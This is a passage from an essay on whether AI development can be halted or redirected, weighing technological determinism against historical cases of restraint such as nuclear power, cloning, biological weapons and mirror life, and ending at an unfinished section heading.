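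Scholars of technology have long disagreed about how much choice people have over its course, and differences in time scale can resolve part of the disagreement. Scholars who study a single invention closely tend to find many choices, as engineers, customers and officials argue about what the machine should be. Those who study whole continents over several centuries find that armies nearly everywhere ended up with guns. Both can be right, because competition has time to eliminate the losing choices over centuries but not over a few years. AI governance is concerned with years and decades, and neither pattern reliably predicts what happens over that span.

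Selection of this kind also requires rivals, a large advantage, and freedom for the rivals to pursue it, and these conditions may not hold. A treaty that bound every serious competitor would remove the pressure, since none would fall behind by complying. Enforcing such a treaty would be difficult because no authority stands above states and each would gain by cheating. That is a serious obstacle, but it depends on how the world is currently organized. If the theory is right, AI is hard to stop because of rivalry, which governments have at times managed to limit.

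Jedlička reports that the historian Alex Roland compares technology to something that opens a door. People choose to open the door by inventing the technology, and then choose whether to walk through it by using it. Adaptationists would answer that an army can't refuse a technology for long once its enemy has adopted it. That is true where the technology helps the enemy, and Barnett and colleagues assume that AI helps whoever adopts it. The people who want a halt think that sufficiently capable AI may kill its owners along with everyone else, and a weapon that did so would give them no advantage. Competition would not eliminate such a weapon in time, because it weeds out harmful technologies only after they have harmed their adopters, and here the first such harm would kill everyone. But the possibility of such harm means that the incentive to build AI depends on how dangerous governments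 believe it to be, and they can change their minds about that.

### What "eventually" leaves open

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a long-run version of determinism that he calls the "technological completion conjecture". It holds that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to sand poured into a box that represents the space of possible capabilities. Where the sand piles up first depends on how one pours, but with enough pouring the whole box fills.

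Bostrom explains how his conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of research would reach it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent and successful ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second case. The conjecture therefore can't be used to prove that such a ban must fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that it will.

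Bostrom's reasoning is still a problem for a permanent halt. The "if" clause is about research as a whole, and a halt on AI would leave the rest of science running. Bostrom expects that other research would then lead to the neglected capabilities indirectly, or that better instruments and understanding would make them so easy to develop directly that a tiny effort would be enough. Chips would keep improving for other purposes, and mathematicians might find better training methods by accident. Inspectors who needed to monitor only a few huge data centres in the first year of a ban might have to monitor ordinary offices by the fortieth. Supporters of a halt accept much of this, which is why *The Closing Window* argues that a long restraint would need limits on research too.

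But Bostrom claims much less than the Mechanize founders do. He allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a quite different time or not at all. He compares the future to a journey in which nobody may be able to predict where a traveller will be after one hour, even if it is quite certain that she will have arrived after five. People who worry about AI are mostly worried about the early, less predictable part of the journey. He also thinks that even if every possible capability does arrive, the results may depend on the order in which they arrive, the laws and customs of the time, individual choices and chance. A capability may also exist without anyone using it.

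Even if the same technologies will eventually be developed, the order in which they arrive can make the intervening century very good or very bad. Suppose scientists will some day be able to design new viruses and to make a vaccine against any virus within a week. Designed viruses would be much less frightening if the vaccine technology came first, but the reverse order could allow a catastrophe before the vaccines were available.

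The tech tree fixes the order in which two technologies arrive only when one requires the other. Lenses had to come before telescopes because a telescope needs lenses. When neither technology requires the other, money and law can decide which comes first. The tech tree therefore doesn't support Barnett and colleagues' claim that the order isn't open to choice.

The argument that AI's course is fixed is stronger when it concerns the form AI takes, meaning whether it replaces workers or assists them. A machine that does a whole job is more scalable than one that needs a person beside it, and companies will notice. But how much a company gains from full automation depends on the rules that apply to it and its rivals. Airlines fly large passenger jets with two pilots because regulators require it. An airline could save money by using only one, but its rivals must also use two, so obeying the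 rule doesn't put it at a disadvantage. A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce across borders and might be unwise, but it would not be impossible merely because full automation is cheaper.

The essay implies that the timing of the AI revolution isn't fixed, since it says the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to begin it. It then argues that delay would be a mistake, mainly because full automation would bring abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. That may be true, but it is an argument about what people should do, and in an essay mostly about what they can't do, it takes up little space.

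### Petrov, coordination and frozen water

Some of the essay's critics think history is less orderly than a stream in a valley. They argue that most decisions matter little, but a few matter enormously and allow one person to change the course of events. Their chief example is Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the system reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported the warning as genuine, the Soviet Union might have launched a nuclear attack in response. The critics argue that if history contains many such forks, its possible paths should diverge over time rather than converge.

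A determinist can reasonably reply that Petrov may have decided whether civilisation survived, but had no influence on what it would invent. The determinist can allow for catastrophes, as Bostrom's "if" clause does, and keep the rest of the theory. Different events can also lead to the same outcome. Competition could pull societies back towards the same technologies after every accident, much as a marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it first hits the side.

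Printing is a better example for the critics. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but its effects there were modest because they needed thousands of different characters. In Europe, where printers used an alphabet, its effects were enormous. So knowing which technologies will exist isn't enough to know what will happen, though the example doesn't show that anyone could have prevented printing.

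Petrov's case is also more relevant to a temporary halt than to the whole course of technology. A government's decision to stop AI for ten years could well depend on a few people in one frightening week, but nobody can plan for such a week to turn out well.

Another reply is that determinists treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. The ability to act together has changed over time, even though states and companies still compete and each finds it hard to hold back alone. Families that once settled disputes by feud now take them to court, because people built institutions that made this safe. If humanity keeps getting better at acting as a group, it might one day choose among technologies as deliberately as a single careful person would. The essay's picture of a stream would then be wrong about the future, even though it describes the past correctly.

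The best objection to relying on a future ability to halt or redirect AI is that it will take too long to develop. Countries usually need decades to build an international institution they trust, whereas AI companies release more capable models every few months. Even people who put their hopes in coordination tend to describe it as a race against the technology.

The determinist's case is weaker if they concede that AI development can be delayed. A five-year delay gives governments five more years to learn how to check on one another, which could make a further delay easier. This isn't guaranteed, since governments might waste the time or rivalry might grow worse. Still, "we can only delay it" is less final than it seems if people can use the delay to improve their chances of extending it.

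One critic, Keller, agrees with much of the theory. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts the label "technodeterminist" and thinks that the way a society produces things largely determines what kind of society it is. Rice farming, for instance, requires shared irrigation, so it encourages more cooperation than wheat farming does. This view makes Keller worry about AI, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well. The Mechanize essay offers almost no argument to the contrary.

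Keller also takes the essay's metaphor literally. Water flows downhill, but the world's water isn't all at the bottom of the Mariana Trench. Some is in clouds and mountain lakes, and some has been ice for over a million years. Similarly, incentives can push in one direction for a very long time without taking full effect. The Amish still live without much of modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult.

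The Amish are a poor model for AI, though. They can refuse cars because their neighbours' cars don't force them to drive. But if AI is as powerful as both sides expect, one country that builds it will change life in all the others, so a halt on dangerous AI fails if even one country builds it anyway.

Keller's other argument, that the route matters even if the outcome is fixed, is harder to answer. The British Empire was bound to lose its larger colonies eventually, because it cost too much to run from a small island. But the United States fought a war to leave, Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, and in India independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. These differences mattered greatly to the people who lived through them, and they still shape those countries today. Economists call this path dependence. A determinist could reply that competition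 will dictate the route as well, but that theory would have to predict details, and the evidence from aluminium and the Aztecs is much too coarse to support such predictions.

Keller doesn't oppose AI or want the United States to stop alone. Delay also harms people, such as those who will die on the roads if trade unions manage to hold up self-driving cars. But speeding up leaves society less time to prepare, which increases every risk of the transition. In Keller's view, anyone who works to hasten the transition has made a choice and should defend it rather than "pretend that they're helplessly caught in the current".

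### Does belief in inevitability confirm itself?

Merton, the sociologist whom the Mechanize founders quote on simultaneous discovery, is better known for the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Jedlička gives the standard example, in which customers wrongly believe that their bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He complains that forecasts of AI's effects often leave out how people will react to the forecasts.

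The belief that AI is unstoppable might be self-fulfilling, like a bank run. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society come under pressure to get there first. They trace this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that machines would surpass humans, partly because the prize would be so great that people would stop at nothing to win it. A company that expects AI to transform society starts to race, and its rivals take this as proof that the technology is coming and that they should hurry.

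Believing that a race is inevitable can help cause one, but only if each company prefers to hold back when the other does and to race when the other races. Suppose two companies each get 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A company that thinks the other will race with probability *q* can expect 4(1 − *q*) points from holding back and 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*, from racing. Holding back is therefore better only if *q* is less than one third. Two companies that trust each other to hold back will both do so, while two that believe a race is inevitable will both race, even though both would have preferred not to.

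If a company that races alone gets 5 points instead, and the other payoffs stay the same, it can expect 5 − 3*q* from racing. That is more than the 4 − 4*q* it can expect from holding back, whatever the value of *q*. Each company therefore races whatever it believes about its rival, even if it is certain that the other will hold back. In that case, calling the race inevitable merely describes the situation. People could change it by changing the payoffs, for example with penalties, but not by being more hopeful.

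Fisher and Severini also argue that confidence in AI's future is based less on technical knowledge than experts think. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", each with strong and weak versions. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, consider the transformation inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely. The disagreement comes from different views on whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what shape technological progress takes.

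Past data may do little to settle what shape the curve of technological progress has. Kurzweil accepts that each single technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. But he thinks each new technology starts a steeper curve, so that progress as a whole is exponential. His critic Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole is an S-curve too. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so both men had to choose a curve largely on other grounds. Both kinds of curve have produced poor forecasts. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had begun by extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the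 latest.

AI has advanced very quickly since Fisher and Severini wrote, which counts against sceptics who expected it to stall. But this progress isn't evidence that AI development is inevitable, because the results companies get by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI don't show that they had to spend the money.

If belief in inevitability affects governance, we would expect some lawmakers to hold it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and grouped passages by theme. Senators and industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI promises enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator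 Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability has a "direct impact" on how senators see their task. Her quotations show that some senators and some executives talk alike, but not who influenced whom. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal's comparison to a gold rush with too few law enforcers is an argument for more enforcement. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models, so he still wanted control despite his doubts about a pause. Leach's figures for industry's dominance are also uncertain, because she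 counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants but her own list of witnesses has 21 names.

She does identify a contradiction in the industry's position. Its witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also as so delicate that heavy regulation might hold it back. Accelerationism contains the same contradiction.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) find determinism in texts where it is much less expected. They compared Andreessen's manifesto with a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt, and with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms such as discrimination. They examined how each text describes the future, society, science and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three treat the future as settled unless people adopt the author's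 remedy. That future is abundance through free markets for Andreessen, extinction for MIRI and deepening inequality for DAIR.

This stretches the word too far. Someone who warns that a house will burn down unless the neighbours fetch water doesn't think the loss is inevitable. A group that calls for an off switch must believe somebody could use it, and DAIR explicitly defends the right to refuse to build a technology. The texts do all tend to present one remedy as the only alternative to disaster, which may well narrow the debate, but in a different way. The sample is also very small, with one text for each camp.

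Governments talk like this too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach suspected a lock-in, in which governments that have promised a lot and invested accordingly need their promises to come true. The prediction could plausibly fulfil itself this way, because the spending creates companies and jobs that politicians then want to protect.

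Studies of rhetoric do not show that it affects policy, however. A government may fund AI because its officials believe AI is inevitable, or it may want AI for other reasons and use inevitability as a convenient justification. The documents would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers could follow a bill through its drafts to see whether lawmakers dropped a provision because they thought it futile. They could also give some randomly chosen officials an argument for inevitability and compare their support for a treaty with that of the other officials.

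The prophecy can also be self-defeating. Jedlička expects the approach of very powerful AI to provoke resistance, which could slow or redirect its development before it arrives. Some people signed the open letter of March 2023 because they believed that dangerous AI was coming soon.

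## Have societies stopped technologies that people wanted?

The founders of Mechanize argue that people can refuse a technology only if something else does the same job or its advantages take a long time to arrive. If they are right, history should contain no case of people giving up a technology that offered them large, quick gains. Two collections of cases help test this claim.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, surveys technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. In a forum comment, Maas put his working list at about 160 candidates and added that many still needed much more analysis. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a planned national computer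 network. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict, and often better than people expected at the time, though he doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, set a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, and then studied the promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three that they have investigated:

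- nuclear power
- geoengineering, which means cooling the planet deliberately, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere
- human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine

Human genetic engineering and various weapons appear there only as "plausible" cases that nobody at AI Impacts has examined.

Rick Korzekwa summed up the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* and concluded that social norms can hold back technologies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, especially when regulations back them up. One reason is that regulators lean towards refusing approval, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but gives them little credit for approving something good.

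Korzekwa acknowledges that the weakest point in his evidence is that the people who could have pursued a technology may not have been the ones who would have gained from it. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer might not have sold any more doses. He therefore can't tell whether the incentive people resisted was closer to $1 trillion or $10 billion.

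### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger notes that no American reactor begun after 1978 was completed until 2023. He blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, for tightening its requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build.

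Regulation also kept nuclear plants from getting cheaper later. Manufacturers usually learn by building, so each doubling of the total built cuts the cost by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction is 10 per cent, an industry that grows from 50 plants to 400 doubles three times and cuts the cost of a plant by about 27 per cent. If the industry stops at 50, it never gets that reduction, and opponents can still correctly say that nuclear power is too expensive.

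Some other countries gave up nuclear power, while others kept building reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut the last of them in 2023. France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity, and China is still building them. Heninger thinks American regulation nevertheless slowed the technology everywhere, because the countries that still build reactors use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, is based on one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969.

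Institutions and economics are hard to separate here, because regulators caused part of nuclear power's high cost, but not all of it. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. They could also burn coal and gas instead. This fits the Mechanize founders' rule about substitutes, but only from a utility's point of view. Coal smoke harmed the people who breathed it, and AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries lose thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year by forgoing nuclear power.

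The restraint on nuclear power has also turned out to be reversible. C3 News Mag reports that Constellation Energy will reopen the Three Mile Island plant and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, which needs power for AI. The plant's notoriety did not prevent this once a customer wanted its electricity in particular and could pay for it.

### Cloning and gene editing

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning in the following years, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States has never passed a federal ban. A few fertility doctors announced in the early 2000s that they would clone babies, but no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

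Germline editing, which makes heritable changes to an embryo's DNA, has gone further. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The norm against germline editing did not prevent the experiment, but the punishment may well have discouraged others from repeating it.

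A columnist for TechCentral.ie suggests that restrictions on both technologies last because there is a clear case against using them as well as "a general unpleasantness factor", so most people agree without thinking hard about it. That seems right, but few people stood to gain much from either technology, which also matters. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and parents would not want those odds. Couples who fear passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead.

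Human cloning has been stopped so far, and germline editing nearly so, but few people were strongly tempted to pursue either. Laws and disgust had to deter only a small number of ambitious doctors, not large companies or armies. These cases therefore give little reason for optimism about stopping a technology that could make its owner rich within a year.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Nearly every country has joined it, but it did not provide for inspections.

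The Soviet Union joined the treaty and expanded its biological weapons programme. An organization called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on turning anthrax, smallpox, plague and the Marburg virus into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union broke the treaty for about twenty years, and nobody could prove it until President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the deception in 1992.

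The treaty had some value. Heninger notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme, and that the taboo against these weapons is among the strongest. But the treaty pushed the largest programme into secrecy instead of ending it.

The weak military value of biological weapons explains part of the restraint. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needs them as a deterrent. Nixon therefore gave up little when he renounced them. But the Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons and still thought biological weapons were worth the expense, so weak military value alone doesn't explain why other countries abstained.

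Inspections might have helped. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors verify that members destroy their stocks, and the Soviet Union and the United States limited their nuclear missiles under treaties that let each check the other's compliance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites such limits as a precedent for AI but acknowledges that such agreements are rare.

International agreements to stop a technology are rare partly because each side wants the other to go first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its atomic bombs once international controls were in place to stop everyone else from making any. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan was never adopted. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one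 country's lead. An American plan to freeze AI while American companies are ahead would have the same defect.

### Moratoria called by scientists

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new method of splicing genes from one organism into another. They wanted time to work out how dangerous it was. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Researchers there agreed on safety rules that were stricter for more hazardous experiments, and most of the work then resumed.

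The Asilomar moratorium was a conditional pause, and it achieved what its organizers wanted. They never tried to stop genetic engineering, so it is little evidence of whether scientists could have. The pause also depended on a small community, mostly in the United States, whose members expected to resume work soon. Soviet weapons scientists ignored the moratorium.

Later pauses were longer and had less clear results. In January 2012 influenza researchers suspended experiments on how the bird flu virus H5N1 might spread between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make dangerous viruses more transmissible or deadlier, and it resumed funding in 2017 under a new review procedure. Both pauses ended without settling whether such research was worth the risk. They delayed the work and gave institutions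 time to write rules, but anyone who had hoped to end this kind of research would count them as failures.

A taboo can also lapse suddenly. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, according to Korzekwa, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. He concludes that a few prestigious people in a small field can do a great deal to make research acceptable or unacceptable. Outdoor experiments were still difficult. In 2021 Harvard researchers postponed a test flight in Sweden that would not have released any particles, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region.

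The newest example is mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect such a bacterium, and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a stop to work towards such organisms and published a 299-page technical report, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»*. Several of them had been trying to make mirror life possible. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* credits them with halting progress in their own field and asks why AI researchers have not done the same.

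Biologists agreed early to stop short of making mirror bacteria. Nobody can make one yet, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects that scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years. No company sells one, and no army is waiting for one. Yet Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is proving harder than one might think, despite near-agreement among experts. Separate mirror molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and kz24.news reports in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* that scientists are not asking for a ban on all mirror biology. They have to allow research on the molecules while forbidding anyone to assemble them into an organism. Nobody will know for many years whether this can work, so the case shows that scientists can agree to stop, but not yet that the agreement will hold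 once stopping means giving up something valuable.

### Forgotten cases and unwanted technologies

Any list of restrained technologies is a biased sample. One bias makes restraint look too common, and another, which Maas stresses, makes it look too rare. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but they rarely hear about weapons that nobody built, some of which may never have been recorded. Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and few people have heard of it. Even when historians find such a case, they may assume that the technology could never have worked, although its designers believed that it could and dropped it for other reasons.

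The opposite bias exaggerates how much restraint societies have shown. Giving up nuclear-powered aircraft took little restraint, because they were expensive and heavy and could crash with a reactor on board. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, so its absence wasn't restraint. Maas also includes electric cars, which lost their share of the American market after the 1900s partly, he says, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. The poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation.

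AI Impacts' narrower definition excludes many of these cases. Three studies remain, and Korzekwa's doubt about who would have profited applies to all of them. Geoengineering is also a young technology for a problem whose worst harms lie in the future, so it is not very surprising that no country has used it yet.

We also can't calculate a success rate from either collection to estimate the odds for AI, because nobody has counted how many technologies people have seriously tried to stop. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates were real successes, the rate would be 80 per cent if people had tried to stop 200 technologies, but 1 per cent if they had tried to stop 16,000.

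But covid challenge trials and American nuclear power each disprove the claim that people always build what is useful, since one counterexample is enough. The Mechanize founders' narrower rule, about technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage, is harder to disprove. None of the technologies above would have given such an advantage to those who held back.

Nuclear weapons come closest to being a technology that people wanted and societies stopped. The United States, the Soviet Union and others built them despite the danger. Sweden could have built them by the late 1950s but gave up its programme in 1968, because its leaders decided that a small arsenal would cost too much and might draw the country into a war, and public opinion had turned against the bomb. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though many more have the means to make them. Governments have limited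 the spread of the bomb fairly well, but they failed to prevent its invention, which is what people who want to stop dangerous AI before it exists would need to do.

### How AI compares

Societies have tended to restrain a technology for longer when few people could make it, when its facilities were easy to see, when it gave little military advantage and when most people found it repellent. No case had all of these features, and four cases are too few to show which mattered most.

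| | Few producers | Visible facilities | Weak military advantage | Shared revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes, for electricity alone | In some countries |
| Cloning and germline editing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Mostly states | No | Partly | Yes |
| Mirror life | Yes, so far | No | Unclear | Among scientists |
| Frontier AI | Yes | For training only | No | No |

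AI is easier to restrain because it has few producers. A handful of companies make the leading models, and Carlsmith adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that they all depend on large amounts of computing power from one very specific supply chain. Heninger argues that this kind of concentration makes it easier to stop innovation than to stop the spread of existing technology. Most new work in an industry happens in a few cities, and if regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. During the covid pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but theirs worked less well.

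This is less comforting for AI than for vaccines, because China already has a strong AI industry, and Heninger concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* describes the race as the product of capital, fear and expertise that "no single regulator commands". US regulators could restrict American AI roughly as they restricted American reactors, but that would not be enough to halt or redirect AI development worldwide.

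The largest data centres are about as hard to hide as power stations. But Korzekwa observes that, while inspectors who find a half-built reactor know what it is for, they may not be able to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. A finished model is a file that can be copied, so the best historical comparison is encryption, which the US government classified as a munition in 1954 and banned from export without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program free of charge, and copies spread around the world. Banks and online shops also needed encryption, and the government loosened its rules in 1996 and dropped most of them in 2000. A halt that comes after a dangerous model has leaked would resemble the attempt to control encryption much more than the end of nuclear construction.

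The advantages AI offers are what make it hardest to stop. Armies want it, and companies can earn money from it at every stage of its development. Maas found that states and companies more easily abandoned technologies that needed many years of work before anyone could sell anything. A commenter on Heninger's LessWrong essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly contrasts AI with nuclear power. The commenter argues that politicians will find it harder to support strict rules for AI because developers can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

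Heninger had already answered part of this in 2023. He wrote that politicians don't know that AI will bring enormous wealth, only that somebody is telling them so, as somebody did about nuclear power. That was a reasonable reply when AI companies had mostly promises to offer, but it has become weaker as their products have earned more money and done more of the promised work.

As for revulsion, many people are afraid of AI, but many also use it every day, which was never true of anthrax. A serious accident could turn more of the public against AI. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But Korzekwa warns that nobody can predict what the public will learn from a disaster. Chernobyl was a good argument for building reactors responsibly, but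 much of the public concluded that there should be none at all. Scientists could help create a taboo, as the mirror-life biologists did, but Korzekwa doubts that this works in a field where so many people have already built their careers.

Restraint on AI may also have to be more complete than restraint on any of these technologies. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so a ban that prevents most stations also prevents most of the waste. When He Jiankui defied a worldwide norm, the result was a scandal involving a few children. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, as Korzekwa thinks possible, restraint would have to prevent every such system, and restraint only as effective as that on nuclear power would fail.

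## Can institutions break a technological trend by refusing?

Most of the restraints that historians have found look like delays. American biologists went back to splicing genes after seven months, and Three Mile Island is due to reopen. A determinist can accept all of this, because they think a delayed technology still arrives eventually. People who want to halt or redirect AI may need a rupture, a break that ends a trend or changes its course. They also need institutions with negative capacity, which is the ability to refuse, stop or withdraw something rather than to build or promote it.

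Lawyers have worked out what it takes to stop something dangerous once it is running, and some philosophers on the left have argued that an interruption can be worth having for its own sake. Among these philosophers, Walter Benjamin wrote in 1940 about progress and fascism, and Benjamin Noys, the critic of accelerationism, was arguing with other theorists about capitalism. Applying their ideas to AI governance goes beyond what either of them argued.

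### The emergency brake

In 1940 Walter Benjamin, a German Jewish critic in exile in France, wrote notes for an essay on the concept of history. Marx had called revolutions the locomotive of world history. Benjamin suggested that they might instead be an attempt by the passengers, "namely, the human race", to pull the emergency brake.

As Noys (2013) explains in *Emergency Brake*, Benjamin was criticizing the German Social Democrats, who thought that technological progress was carrying them towards socialism. Benjamin believed that nothing had corrupted the German working class so much as the notion that it was "moving with the current". People who expect progress to deliver a just society can wait for it calmly, and meanwhile they overlook the damage progress is doing. Benjamin's complaint is about how believing in determinism affects people, so it would hold even if determinism were true.

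Noys connects the note to a radio talk for children that Benjamin gave in 1932 about the Tay Bridge disaster in Scotland. On 28 December 1879 the bridge collapsed in a storm while a train was crossing, and everyone on board died. The stationmaster sent out a second locomotive to see what had happened. The driver moved slowly along the bridge until he saw by moonlight that the middle section was gone, then braked so hard that the engine nearly jumped the rails.

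Whether a halt to AI would be "only a delay" depends on what lies ahead. A train that stops for an hour on sound track reaches the same station an hour late. On the Tay Bridge, stopping changed the outcome, although the driver did nothing else. Comparing a halt to braking a train can't show which situation AI development is in. The comparison appeals to people who already believe there is a gap in the bridge, whereas an accelerationist sees sound track and an unnecessary stop.

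Benjamin makes a stronger claim in his notes, that a classless society would be the interruption of historical progress and not its final goal. In an October 2020 talk, transcribed in The New Polis' *The Politics Of Pause, Struggling Over Speed For Better Futures* (2026), Noys describes this interruption as "both the goal and another way off the train". Similarly, someone who breaks an addiction has already gained something before deciding what to do with the money saved. If a technological race is wrong partly because it carries people along without their consent, then a society that became able to stop it would be better off at once, even if it then let development continue.

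### The restrainer

Noys also borrows the katechon, Greek for "the one who restrains", from the Bible. In the Second Letter to the Thessalonians, it is an unnamed power that holds back lawlessness and the coming of the Antichrist. Readers have often taken this power to be the Roman Empire. But the Antichrist has to come before Christ can return, so the restrainer delays salvation as well as disaster. Accelerationists argue in much the same way that slowing AI would postpone cures along with dangers.

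Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, identified the katechon, or restrainer, with the state, because the state holds back chaos and civil war. After the war, this let him excuse his support for the Nazis by saying he had preferred order to chaos. Noys thinks the excuse badly understates Schmitt's enthusiasm. Noys keeps the idea of a restrainer but identifies it with "past and present struggles" to reform capitalism or break with it. He thinks people should defend and revive the reforms that earlier movements won. He wants such struggles to "decommodify" life by taking things people need out of the market, as a public health service does with medical care.

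For Schmitt, a single sovereign power does the restraining and everyone else depends on it, while for Noys, many groups do it over generations. Fears of a state strong enough to halt a technology apply most directly to Schmitt's version. But Noys's version also needs the state, because most of the victories he wants to defend are laws. Trade unions may win a limit on working hours, but inspectors and courts have to enforce it, as they would a halt on AI.

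### A stop without a plan

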